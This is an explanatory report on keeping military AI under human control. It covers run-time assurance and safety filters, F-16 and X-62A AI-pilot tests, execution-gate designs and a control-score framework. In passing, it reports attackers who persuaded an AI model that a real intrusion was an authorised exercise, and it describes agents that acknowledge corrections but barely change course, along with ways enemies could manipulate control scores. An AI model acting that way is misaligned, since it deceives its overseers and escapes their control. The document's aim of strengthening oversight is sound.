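The Minab strike supports the broader claim that early choices matter. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets. The Pentagon had cut the civilian-harm teams, and senior officers reportedly chose not to recheck old intelligence. People made all of these decisions well before anyone approved the strike, and they could have decided differently without any new kind of software.

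Ramos takes nearly the opposite view for fighting on the ground. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are simple. But he argues that a child crouching by a city street could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a soldier has to work out which from behaviour and context. "AI computes; it does not judge," he writes, and he doubts that more data or computing power will change that. Nobody can write a rule for every such scene in advance, which is also a problem for Annett and Giordano's proposal.

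His own story doesn't support his argument well, since he was there to use his judgment and still got it wrong. His claim that machines "structurally cannot" replace human judgment is also too confident, because today's recognition software may be a poor guide to what later systems can do. His case for keeping a person in charge is stronger where it rests on responsibility. He told his commander at once that the decision had been his. Nobody has publicly done the same for Minab, where the decisions were spread across databases, staff cuts, ignored warnings and a list that staff had prepared in minutes.

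## How can software stop an autonomous system from taking an unsafe action?

People who approve a machine's actions sometimes miss its mistakes, so engineers also build software that can override an unsafe command before it takes effect. The US Air Force has flown F-16 fighters with such software since 2014 and credits it with saving at least 12 pilots. This method works well for limits that engineers can write as a formula, such as a minimum altitude, but is much less useful for deciding whether a target is lawful.

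### A simple program that supervises a complicated one

Engineers call the method *run-time assurance*, because the software checks commands while the vehicle is operating and does not rely only on tests done beforehand. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, survey the field for the Air Force Research Laboratory. The basic design has four parts:

- The *main controller* flies the aircraft or steers the vehicle. It may be a person, an autopilot or a neural network, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
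- The *monitor* reads the vehicle's position, speed and other measurements, along with the main controller's latest command.
- The *backup controller* carries out a simple manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance, such as braking to a stop or flying in a circle.
- The *switching rule* determines when the backup takes over and when the main controller gets control back.

This design lets engineers verify only the simple parts, the monitor and the backup. Neural networks are often too complex to prove much about, and their developers keep changing them. If the monitor and backup work the same way whatever the main controller does, developers can update the neural network without needing a new proof. Hobbs and colleagues warn that developers still need some confidence in the main controller. A fighter whose AI pilot triggered the backup every few seconds might be safe but would be useless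 for its missions.

The monitor also has to account for what will happen next, because a vehicle can be within its limits now but unable to stay there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which no brakes could stop in time. They therefore count a vehicle as safe only if its controls can keep it within the limits from then on.

### The mathematics of a safety filter

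Some designs hand control to the backup completely. Others, known as safety filters, change the command by the smallest amount that keeps the vehicle safe. One common filter works as follows. Let x be the vehicle's state, meaning its position, speed and so on, and let h(x) be a number that measures its safety margin. The vehicle is within its limits when h(x) ≥ 0. At every moment, the filter takes the command that the main controller wants and picks the closest available command that satisfies

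dh/dt + αh ≥ 0.

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a positive number the designer chooses. The condition lets the margin shrink, but never faster than α times the remaining margin. Once the margin reaches zero, it cannot shrink further. Engineers call such a function h a *control barrier function*.

If a drone is flying straight at a forbidden zone and software can set its speed directly, then dh/dt = −v, where h is the distance to the zone in metres and v is the closing speed in metres per second. The condition becomes −v + αh ≥ 0, or v ≤ αh. With α = 0.5 per second, a drone 120 m from the zone may approach at no more than 0.5 × 120 = 60 m/s. If the AI pilot requests 80 m/s, the filter reduces this to 60 m/s, the closest speed allowed. A request for 45 m/s goes through unchanged. At 40 m from the zone, the limit is 20 m/s.

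If the AI pilot keeps commanding 80 m/s, the drone follows the falling cap, and its distance from the zone after t seconds is 120e^(−0.5t) metres. It is 40 m away after about 2.2 seconds and 1 m away after about 9.6 seconds, but in the model it never enters the zone. A larger α would let the drone fly faster near the zone, so it would have to brake later and harder.

No real drone can change its speed instantly. To follow the cap, this one would have to start slowing at 30 m/s², about three times the acceleration of gravity. If it can slow at only 10 m/s², it needs 180 m to stop from 60 m/s, so it will fly into the zone even though the filter approved its speed. The designer therefore has to include the stopping distance in the margin, which becomes h = d − v²/2a for a distance d, speed v and maximum deceleration a. Hobbs and colleagues use an equivalent formula for a car approaching a wall.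 With this margin, the drone's highest safe speed at 120 m is about 49 m/s.

A fighter jet's motion is so complicated that engineers often cannot write down its safe states as a formula. The software can instead simulate a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current position and check that the aircraft stays within its limits. For vehicles with limited controls, *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) proposes a filter whose solution a computer can calculate directly, without a search.

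Any of these calculations can fail if the position data is wrong. Suppose the drone is 10 m from the zone but a navigation error makes the distance appear to be 40 m. The simple filter lets it approach at 20 m/s, and it crosses the boundary about 0.6 seconds later. Designers can subtract the largest error they expect from the margin, but an enemy who jams or fakes satellite navigation signals may cause a larger one.

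### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The best evidence that run-time assurance works comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. The Air Force Research Laboratory developed it with NASA and Lockheed Martin, the maker of the F-16. It is meant to stop pilots from flying working aircraft into the ground, for instance after passing out or becoming disoriented. Such accidents account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths (Weber, 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*).

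Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another jet, radioed him three times to recover. Around the time of the third call, the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over, levelled the wings and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

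*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors the terrain and the aircraft's path. When it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up. The pilot is the untrusted main controller in this arrangement, since the pilot may be unconscious.

Auto GCAS waits until the last moment because fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose. It is required to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision, according to Air Combat Command, which is responsible for most of the Air Force's fighters. In its first save, the system pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. If it pulled up much earlier, it would also interrupt attacks that pilots could have completed safely. Pilots can override the system, as Defence Blog notes, and frequent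 interruptions would give them a reason to. However, waiting leaves very little room to recover if a prediction is late or inaccurate.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated, so one may be older. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths in this kind of accident. Counting a save means judging what the pilot would otherwise have done, but cases like the one in 2016 leave little doubt. The technology moved to the F-35 in 2019, and the same developers have built a version that prevents collisions between aircraft.

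### A gentler filter

Auto GCAS takes over completely for a few seconds. Singletary and colleagues wanted a filter that would take control gradually and leave the pilot some influence even near a limit. They tested it in September 2024 on the X-62A, also called VISTA, a modified F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School flies at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The filter, called Guardrails, blends two commands:

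actual command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh).

The backup is a level 180-degree turn. The margin h is roughly the smallest margin the aircraft would have during that turn if it began immediately, and the constant β controls how early the filter begins to change the pilot's command. λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit, so the pilot flies as usual, and it reaches 1 at the limit, where the backup has full control. If λ is 0.25, the aircraft receives three-quarters of the pilot's command and one-quarter of the backup's.

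Over five flights and 14 test points, the pilot tried to break limits on altitude, location and *g-force*, the load that a hard turn or pull-up puts on the aircraft and crew. The jet stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and it stayed inside its permitted area even when the pilot repeatedly rolled towards the boundary. But it exceeded the g-force limit by fractions of a g, and it bobbed up and down near the altitude floor while the pilot pushed against the filter.

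The safety guarantees that Singletary and colleagues describe as formal apply to a simplified model of the jet. The model treats the aircraft as a single point, ignores wind and simplifies how the controls respond, which is why the real jet exceeded its g-force limit. In some tests the jet also lost speed rapidly, which the filter was not set up to prevent. Singletary runs 3Laws, which sells this kind of safety technology, so independent tests would be useful.

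The paper also claims to demonstrate supervision of AI pilots, although a human pilot flew every test it reports. These tests are still relevant to AI pilots because the filter works on commands regardless of their source, and a person trying hard to break the limits is a demanding test. But an AI pilot could change its commands faster than a human can and might find weaknesses that the test pilot did not.

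In April 2026, the Test Pilot School tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep autonomous vehicles within user-set limits. The same programme also put an outside developer's AI agent on the X-62A. The Air Force Test Center's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* announced the tests but gave no figures for how well the rules worked.

### AI pilots on the X-62A

AI agents had flown the X-62A well before the Guardrails tests. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme aimed to show that AI could take part in a *dogfight*, close combat in which pilots can see each other's aircraft. In an earlier simulator contest, an AI agent had beaten a human pilot in all five matches. However, The Washington Times (2024) reported that nobody had trained that agent to obey the rules that keep pilots safe.

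The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that agents from ACE and from one of its own programmes flew 12 tests on the X-62A against simulated opponents in December 2022. DARPA (2023) quoted a test team member who said there were no major problems, though the real aircraft behaved differently from the simulations in some respects. Edwards Air Force Base reported that by September 2023 the X-62A had made 21 test flights and the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

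That September, an AI-flown X-62A faced a crewed F-16 for the first time. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and then flew nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (DefenseScoop, 2024). Two pilots sat in the X-62A to monitor it and switch between AI agents, but they never had to take over. Officials refused to say how often the AI won. They said the purpose was to show that they could test such agents safely (Defense News, 2024, *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet*). The following May, Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, rode in the aircraft while AI flew it at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

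ACE achieved its stated purpose, but it did not show that the AI agents were safe by themselves. The pilots could have stepped in, and the X-62A has onboard protections that the Air Force Test Center's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program* describes as proven over 30 years. Twenty-one flights are also too few to reveal rare failures. An AI agent that failed dangerously on one in 50 flights, on average, would have about a 65 per cent chance of completing 21 flights without an incident.

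The amount of software the team changed is a good argument for run-time assurance. The developers could not have worked at that pace if they had needed to verify the entire AI pilot again after every revision. With a separate filter, they could leave the verified part alone while they improved the rest.

### From a test aircraft to ordinary F-16s

DARPA's successor to ACE, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), aims to develop AI for combat between groups of aircraft beyond visual range, where pilots depend on sensors to find their opponents. It uses standard F-16s fitted with a kit called VENOM, which lets a pilot hand control to an AI agent or take it back by flipping a switch. DARPA (2026) announced on 16 July that an AI agent had flown one of these aircraft at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A test pilot took off, handed control to the agent, and took it back to land.

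Brigadier General James Valpiani, then AIR's programme manager, told Aerospace America that the AI agents would start with dogfights and work up to four aircraft against four. DARPA has put more than $132 million into the programme. On the X-62A, DARPA's agents received "perfect" information about simulated opponents. In AIR, they will have to use the same sensors as human pilots and cope with deception and electronic warfare. By September, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described AI-flown mock dogfights within visual range as routine. Combat beyond that range is still a research goal, and Valpiani acknowledged many hard questions about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it.

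Other teams have also moved towards more realistic tests. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that an AI agent on the X-62A had carried out missile-evasion manoeuvres, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A aircraft hosts Lockheed Martin's tactical AI*. In April an agent used a real infrared sensor to fly 27 intercepts of a T-38, a crewed training jet, over eight flights. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) calls the intercepts successful but does not define success.

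Live sensor data can be noisy or incomplete, which makes safety harder as well as combat, because a filter that keeps two jets apart needs to know where the other jet is. For now, a safety pilot is aboard all these test flights, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. DARPA plans to pass the AI agents on to the Air Force's programme for uncrewed wingmen. Those aircraft will have no pilot aboard to take over, so the Air Force will depend more heavily on software that supervises the AI and on people monitoring it remotely.

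### Why a filter cannot judge most targets

Hobbs and colleagues define safety as a set of inequalities on the vehicle's state. An altitude floor fits this definition because a computer can measure the altitude and subtract the minimum. Some limits that an execution gate might check, such as a boundary on a map, also fit, and a filter could keep any AI pilot within them.

Whether a target is lawful depends mostly on facts that can't be determined from an aircraft's position and speed, such as what a building is for and who is inside it. A filter that relied on the outdated database behind the Minab strike would not have stopped the missiles.

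Designers could try to turn the judgment into a number. For example, a neural network could estimate the probability that a truck under trees is a missile launcher, and h could be that probability minus 0.95. The filter would reliably enforce the 95 per cent threshold, but the monitor would then depend on a neural network, the kind of component that run-time assurance is supposed to constrain. Proportionality has no agreed formula to use as h.

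A safety filter also works best when the margin, h, shrinks gradually. An aircraft approaches a boundary metre by metre, which gives the software time to turn it away. But a strike on the truck can become unlawful if a school bus pulls up beside it, and h would then drop from positive to negative with no warning.

A safe backup action is harder to choose for a weapon than for an aircraft. A pilot who is about to hit the ground almost always wants the aircraft to pull up. The obvious backup for a weapon is to hold fire, but this protects bystanders only until the weapon is released. After release, a missile that cannot change course or destroy itself has no backup. Holding fire may also be the most dangerous choice for a warship with an anti-ship missile seconds away.

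Software can more easily enforce rules about permission, because a program can check whether an approval exists without judging whether it was wise. Hobbs and colleagues mention *temporal logic*, a formal language for rules about order and timing, as another way to specify safety. Engineers could use it to write a rule such as "no release before a commander approves", which depends on the order of events rather than the aircraft's distance from a boundary.

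## What would a system check before it let an AI-proposed action go ahead?

An execution gate would check that the proposal is complete, that it stays within limits people have set, that someone with the authority to allow it has done so, and that the evidence behind it is still valid. There is no public evidence that any American weapon has a gate that makes all four checks.

The most detailed military proposals date from 2026. Burak Oktenli, a researcher in Washington, published his in two articles for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a way to score how much control people still have over a military AI agent. Engineers who work on civilian AI agents face many of the same problems, and their papers supply details that the military proposals leave out.

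Oktenli's first article, published in June, argues that Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment but provides no mechanism for it. If a drone acts by default while an officer watches, any action it completes before the officer can react is, in practice, taken without permission. The AI model's own restraint is a poor substitute, because an enemy may be able to persuade the model to abandon it. In November 2025 an AI developer disclosed that attackers had convinced its model that a real intrusion was an authorised defensive exercise. The model then carried out most of the work in attacks on about thirty organisations. Oktenli therefore wants the binding check outside the model, ideally in hardware the model does not control.

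### The parts of a gate

A gate would start with a *structured proposal*, a form that the AI program fills in instead of writing "strike the launcher". The form lists the action, the weapon, the target's track number and coordinates, and the source and age of each piece of evidence. The gate would reject a form with blanks. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) argues for attaching evidence to each consequential action, because a general case that a system is safe doesn't show that it should take a particular action. For example, a recognition program with an excellent average record may still be working from a poor image of a particular truck.

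The gate compares the form with *machine-readable rules*, such as a boundary on the map or a minimum distance from buildings on the no-strike list. Each rule needs three possible answers: yes, no and unknown. If missing data counted as a yes, the gate would become more permissive whenever a sensor failed. Commanders would set different rules for different missions. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* describes orders ranging from identifying the enemy within a defined area to, in intense fighting with no civilians present, finding and destroying targets there.

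The next step is the *authority check*, which establishes who delegated the action, to which system, and whether the delegation still stands. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) ties each authorisation to an "authority epoch", effectively a version number for the permissions in force. When those permissions change, authorisations from an earlier epoch no longer count as current. *From Evidence to Effect* (2026) uses a similar number to distinguish uninterrupted permission from permission that was withdrawn and later restored. Without such a number, a drone could receive a permit in the morning, miss a recall at noon, and use the old permit when a new order arrived in the afternoon.

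If every check passes, the gate issues a *permit* with a narrow scope and an expiry time, for example, one munition against track 14, inside the box, within the next 120 seconds. A digital signature stops the planning software from forging a permit.

The *executor* is the only component that can release the weapon, and it rejects any command without a valid permit. It also checks again immediately before acting, since a school bus can arrive after the gate has approved the action. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes that software rebuild the authority for an action from the state of the system at that moment, instead of relying on an earlier grant.

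A weapon's executor must also handle lost messages. If a drone fires at a truck and the confirmation never arrives, the planning software may request a second missile for the same truck. *From Evidence to Effect* describes a scheme, designed for ordinary software, in which each request has a unique key and can take effect at most once. When a reply goes missing, the software looks up the key. It may try again only if the record confirms that nothing happened and the permission still holds. If the record is unclear, the request stays pending.

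Finally, a *tamper-evident log* stores each proposal, the rules and evidence used, the decision, and the name of anyone who approved it. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the previous entry, so if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next one. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so a copy has to be kept elsewhere. The log can prove that the gate received a report of a launcher, but not that the report was true.

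### Permit, block or refer

The following procedure is an illustrative synthesis of these proposals. It does not describe any programme's actual software.

```
check every rule against the proposal       (yes, no or unknown)

if any answer is "no"                       -> BLOCK
if any answer is "unknown"                  -> REFER
if no current delegation covers the action  -> REFER
if the action needs a person's approval
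   and none is attached                     -> REFER
otherwise                                   -> PERMIT, with scope and expiry

after REFER, hold for a fixed time:
   an authorised person approves            -> add the approval and any

new facts, then check again
   the person rejects it, or nobody answers -> BLOCK
```

An officer's approval can supply a missing fact or permission, but it cannot override a refusal. Before a strike outside the permitted area can go ahead, someone with the authority to change that area has to change it, and the change gets its own entry in the log.

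If there is no response, the system treats that as a refusal. Oktenli calls this failing toward inaction, and his version has four outcomes: act, hand to a human, hold, or abort. He would also match the human role to the stakes. A drone might move or collect more sensor data without approval, while a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's explicit approval. This is more useful than labelling the whole drone "in the loop" or "on the loop", because the same drone can take harmless and lethal actions within minutes.

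### Why one clean sensor frame should not restore permission

In his second article for the Modern War Institute, from August, Oktenli argues that a weapon's permission should shrink as soon as its evidence deteriorates but return slowly. If permission returned as soon as one reading improved, a weapon whose evidence stayed near the threshold would flip between "fire" and "do not fire", and an enemy could learn to trigger the change.

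In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an armed drone is tracking a missile launcher in a valley but has lost permission to act. It regains permission only if its camera and radar agree for ten seconds, its navigation error stays below 10 metres throughout, and an officer approves the action again.

| Second | Event | May it fire? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The officer approves a strike on track 14, and the gate issues a permit for one munition, valid for 120 seconds | Yes |
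| 40 | Jamming raises the navigation error to 60 metres, and the track jumps between the launcher and a fuel tanker; the permit lapses | No |
| 45 | The targeting program requests release, and the executor refuses | No |
| 70 | One clean frame shows a launcher in the right place; the recovery clock starts | No |
| 71 | The next frames are corrupt, and the clock goes back to zero | No |
| 85–95 | Camera and radar agree for ten seconds, with good navigation; the gate will now accept a new proposal | No |
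| 97 | The gate refers the new proposal to the officer, who can see both trucks | No |
| 110 | The officer identifies the launcher, and the gate issues a second permit | Yes |

The first permit would have run until second 120, so an expiry time alone would not have prevented a strike at second 70. At that point the frame looked clean, but nobody knew which truck the drone had been following.

Even a short waiting period is a strong defence against random noise. If each jammed frame has a 5 per cent chance of looking clean, then at ten frames a second a clean-looking frame will appear every two seconds on average. The chance that ten frames in a row will all look clean is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion, if the errors are independent. But an enemy with a good decoy can keep the picture looking clean throughout a ten-second wait. That is a reason to also require a second kind of sensor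 or a person's confirmation, and Oktenli suggests both.

He also wants each recovered permission tied to the evidence that justified it. If the sensor frame, target track, navigation solution, model version or policy changes before execution, the old permit should no longer apply. Taken literally, this would make the permit useless, since the camera produces a new frame every tenth of a second. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) describes the same problem in civilian software, where a permit bound to a system's exact state detects every change but rejects many harmless ones. Designers would have to decide which changes matter. The track jumping to another truck does, but a new frame showing the same truck in the same place probably doesn't.

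One objection is that an enemy who knows that jamming removes a weapon's permission to fire will jam all the time. Oktenli replies that leaving the permission in place would not defeat the jamming and would only allow the weapon to fire under uncertainty. He proposes that a jammed weapon keep a minimum set of abilities, such as navigating, watching the target and relaying data. It might also remain free to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed.

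Oktenli's reply is right about the danger of firing on bad evidence, but he understates the danger of slow recovery. Although slow recovery stops an enemy from switching permission on too early, it also makes it easier to keep permission off. With a ten-second clock, a short burst of jamming every nine seconds would keep the weapon from ever firing, and Oktenli himself notes that intermittent interference can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming. If the launcher then fires, people may die because the drone held back, so the length of the clock is a military decision as well as a technical one. Oktenli doesn't propose a universal figure, and he accepts that a short-range defence against a mass attack needs a different rule from a drone near civilians.

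The Pentagon could test all this under its existing procedures. According to Oktenli, DoD Manual 5000.101, on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, already calls for tests under electronic attack, adversarial inputs and degraded conditions. He proposes that testers plot the weapon's permissions throughout an attack to see whether they are reduced on time and restored too soon.

### Can a score show how much control is left?

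Sahoo's Agentic Military AI Governance Framework covers AI agents that interpret orders in ordinary language, make plans and use software tools. He identifies six ways people can lose control of such agents and gives each a score from 0, for no control, to 1, for full control.

| What goes wrong | How the framework scores it |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstands an order | 1 minus the average distance between intended and actual meaning |
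| The agent accepts a correction but barely changes what it does | Actual change ÷ intended change, compared with a target |
| The agent's beliefs differ from the operator's | 1 minus the largest gap in confidence, as a share of the maximum allowed |
| Small actions add up to something irreversible | 1 minus the share of an "irreversibility budget" already used |
| The operator's picture of the agent is out of date | 1 minus the time since the last update, as a share of the maximum allowed |
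| Members of a swarm stop responding | The share that respond correctly and follow their last orders |

The overall Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six:

CQS = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆).

The score is the lowest of the measures, so a good result on one cannot offset a bad result on another. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the commander monitors more closely. Below 0.6, the agent may take only reversible actions, and below 0.4 it needs explicit authorisation for each action. Below 0.2, it goes into a predefined safe state, such as returning to base. Software outside the agent enforces these limits, so the score could feed directly into an execution gate.

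In Sahoo's invented example, eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells the drones to ignore the target. One acknowledges the order but shifts only 40 per cent of its sensor time away from the target, and the score falls to 0.58. The commander resets the beliefs that came from the false data, and by minute 45 the score has risen to 0.86.

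The arithmetic in the example is slightly inconsistent. The drone's correction ratio of 0.4 becomes a score of 0.67, which implies a target of 0.6, but the scores at other moments imply a target of 1. With a target of 1 throughout, the overall score would have fallen to 0.40, the edge of the level at which each action needs authorisation. The recovery to 0.86 is also impossible unless someone enlarged the irreversibility budget, which Sahoo doesn't mention, because the score for that budget had already dropped to 0.71 and its running total can only rise. These slips are small, but they show how much the response depends on uncalibrated settings. Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need empirical calibration.

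The irreversibility budget is still useful because it addresses another problem from Oktenli's June article, that a gate can approve a series of steps that each look harmless but together do serious harm. Each action adds between 0, for reading a database, and 1, for transmitting authority to release a weapon, to a running total. When the total reaches the commander's limit, the agent must stop and ask. But the overall score undermines this rule because it treats using the budget the commander gave as a loss of control. An agent that has used more than 40 per cent of its budget scores below 0.6 and may take only reversible actions, so it can hardly ever use the rest.

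The framework treats disagreement the same way. If an agent had noticed the football field in Minab and concluded that the building was a school, while the operator's database still listed a military facility, the framework would have required the agent to flag the conflict, which might have saved the school. But the agent would also have had to defer if the operator insisted, and the operator could then have reset the agent's beliefs and rebuilt them from approved sources, including the outdated database. A low score can mean that the machine is wrong, that the person is wrong, or that an enemy has interfered with the score. Sahoo calls the last possibility "denial-of-governance" and suggests hiding the thresholds and varying them at random within approved ranges. That would make the system harder for an enemy to manipulate, but also harder for its operators to predict.

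### Which rules can software check?

| Rule | Can a gate check it? |
|---|---|
| Stay inside an area | Yes, if the position is accurate |
| Act before a deadline | Yes, with a reliable clock |
| Keep a distance from protected buildings | Yes, but only for buildings on the list |
| Attack only missile launchers | Partly, because a recognition program supplies the answer |
| Do not attack people who are surrendering | Poorly, because it depends on reading their behaviour |
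| Do not cause excessive civilian harm | No, though a gate can enforce a ceiling that a person sets |

If the launcher's crew climb out and raise their hands, a program trained to recognise vehicles still reports a launcher, so the strike passes every rule about area, time and target type. Developers could train another program to recognise surrender, but people surrender in many ways and enemies can fake it. A cruder rule would refer any strike for human review when people are visible outside the vehicle, but this would produce many unnecessary referrals and fail if smoke hid the crew.

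A gate could handle proportionality in a similarly crude way, by referring any strike with an estimated civilian death toll above zero to an officer for judgment. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, say that only human reasoning can currently assess proportionality and the risk to bystanders. They accept that involving people causes delay, but think the better discernment is worth it. The officer's review is only worth the delay if the officer has time and independent information.

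Wrong inputs, such as the outdated record behind the Minab strike, are harder to handle than missing ones. A gate could check how old a record is and whether anything newer contradicts it. A rule that returned "unknown" for old entries would have sent the school to a person for review. It would probably also have sent hundreds of genuine military sites, because planners keep records of fixed targets for years. Commanders would be tempted to relax such a rule during an overwhelming opening assault.

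### Lost links, late answers and changed rules

A gate on the drone can keep working after the radio link fails, using permits it already holds, but a commander can't then withdraw them. If permits last ten minutes, the drone could act for up to ten minutes after a recall it never received. Shortening them to ten seconds reduces that risk but lets an enemy disarm the drone almost immediately by cutting the link.

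Some officers would accept the longer permit. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, argues that AI agents should carry out a commander's intent when cut off, as good subordinates do. He is an Air Force cyber officer who runs dozens of agents in his basement as a hobby, and he acknowledges that this experience doesn't translate to combat. His view conflicts less with Oktenli's than it seems, because he would start with intelligence and cyber operations and hold back from physical force. An agent that loses contact while collecting intelligence can usually continue without killing anyone.

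The checks should add little delay, but referrals may add a lot. If a gate referred a fifth of Maven's claimed 1,000 recommendations an hour to one officer, that officer would have 18 seconds for each. Loosening the rules or proposing fewer strikes would shorten the queue. Where there is no time for a referral, commanders would have to grant the authority in advance, as they do with Aegis.

People also have to write the rules. In Annett and Giordano's scheme, designers encode the basic logic, commanders set the mission's limits and ethical boundaries, and supervisors in the field can override or halt the system. Nichols would put a lawyer in each unit of agents to shape its authorities and boundaries before missions, and would record the model versions, orders, taskings and human interventions. A lawyer with a week to examine a rule may do better than one with 30 seconds to examine a strike,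 but the rule will then apply to situations nobody has seen.

The AI agent must not be able to change the rules. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* says that the part of an agent that proposes actions must be unable to rewrite policy, decisions about evidence, or the record of who has authority. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* allows an agent to earn more freedom through good performance, but only below a ceiling set by a person. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, says that authority should never silently expand. None of this stops a tired commander from widening the permitted area on the map during a battle. The log would record who did it, and requiring a second officer's agreement would make it harder to do carelessly.

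### Where a gate could fit in American aircraft

The Air Force's Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) looks like a natural place for a gate. It is a government-owned set of standard interfaces between mission software and the aircraft it flies, intended for the uncrewed wingmen that will accompany fighters. According to *Compliance by Design II* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, the Air Force validated the architecture on several aircraft in February 2026. In one test, Collins Aerospace software flew General Atomics' YFQ-42A for four hours while a ground operator gave high-level commands.

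The article doesn't describe a permit gate in the architecture. But commands from any company's software pass through the same interfaces, so the government could put one gate there to check every supplier's commands. The gate would need to check only the commands, not the AI model that produced them. Oktenli argues for this kind of arrangement because units will receive systems they did not build and can't fully inspect.

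Recent flights strengthen the case for putting the gate in the aircraft rather than in each AI program. In February, Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury switched in mid-air between the company's own Lattice software and Hivemind, a rival program from Shield AI, and completed the same test points with both. In April, a Northrop Grumman test aircraft switched between three companies' programs during a three-hour flight. If each program had contained its own safeguards, the rules on the use of force could have changed at each switch. A gate in the aircraft would stay the same and could cancel any permit issued to the previous program.

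Lattice already divides roles in a similar way, according to Gerald Mako's *Compliance by Design I* (Lieber Institute, 2026). It breaks an operator's order into tasks for a group of aircraft and proposes actions, but does not independently authorise or carry out lethal force. Mako says much the same of Hivemind, which also uses run-time assurance. These are claims about the companies' designs, and Mako cites no test in which either program was stopped from releasing a weapon without approval.

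Mako also calls both systems "human-on-the-loop". But if the software can only propose a strike, a person is in the loop for that decision, even if the aircraft flies and searches under looser supervision. An approval screen is a weak safeguard if the same program can also send the release command, and an executor that can act only with a permit from outside the program would be much stronger. The published descriptions do not show which arrangement Lattice uses.

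The Air Force has tested the interface and the swapping of software in flight, but the full gate is still a proposal. Oktenli (2026) has published a drone design that adjusts its authority as trust in its sensors changes, with results from 250 simulated runs. In *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, a research pitch to DARPA, he claims that no fielded system governs authority in proportion to trust in this way. He also lists four provisional patents there, so he may have a commercial interest in the requirement he wants the Pentagon to adopt.

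Research on such gates is young even outside the armed forces. Only 72 of the 435 works in the *Always-On Agents* survey dealt with authority. The need for gates is also spreading beyond weapons. In November, Oktenli (2026) discussed AI-assisted planning in *The Army Is Connecting Its Apps. Who Authorizes Their Actions?*, starting with a brigade that hears its supply route may be impassable. AFCEA, a military communications association, reported that Army Cyber Command has 17 teams that use AI agents. The commander said that people still make every decision about risk, and that the command had not "turned any agents loose" to make such decisions.

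## How far have weapons that select their own targets been fielded?

Defensive systems such as Aegis have selected their own targets for decades, but offensive weapons that do so are rarer. There is no public evidence that the United States has fielded one, though the Pentagon is buying drones in large numbers and wants a new command to speed up their adoption. In the best-documented recent case, a Russian drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 appears to have picked its final target without human involvement.

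### Flying, finding and attacking

A drone is an autonomous weapon only if it both selects its target and attacks it on its own. Officials and manufacturers often call a drone "autonomous" without saying which tasks it does alone. A drone may fly itself to an area, even under jamming, but still need a person to pick out a missile launcher. As Outlook India points out, resistance to jamming does not make a drone an autonomous weapon. Another drone may find the launcher with a recognition program but leave the attack to an operator.

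Last-stage lock-on causes much of the confusion about which weapons select their own targets. The operator picks a target on the video feed, and software then steers the drone into it, so the attack can succeed even if the radio link fails.

| System | Flies without a person? | Finds targets without a person? | Attacks targets no person chose? | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
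| US Air Force drone wingmen | Yes, on tasks an operator sets | Not public | No, according to the Air Force | Early production, test shots only |
| US Army autonomous fires battery | Not public | Not public | Not public | Planned experiment |
| Russian and Ukrainian attack drones with lock-on | In the last stage | No | No | In wide use |
| New Ukrainian interceptor drones | For much of the interception | No | No | Announced in June 2026 |
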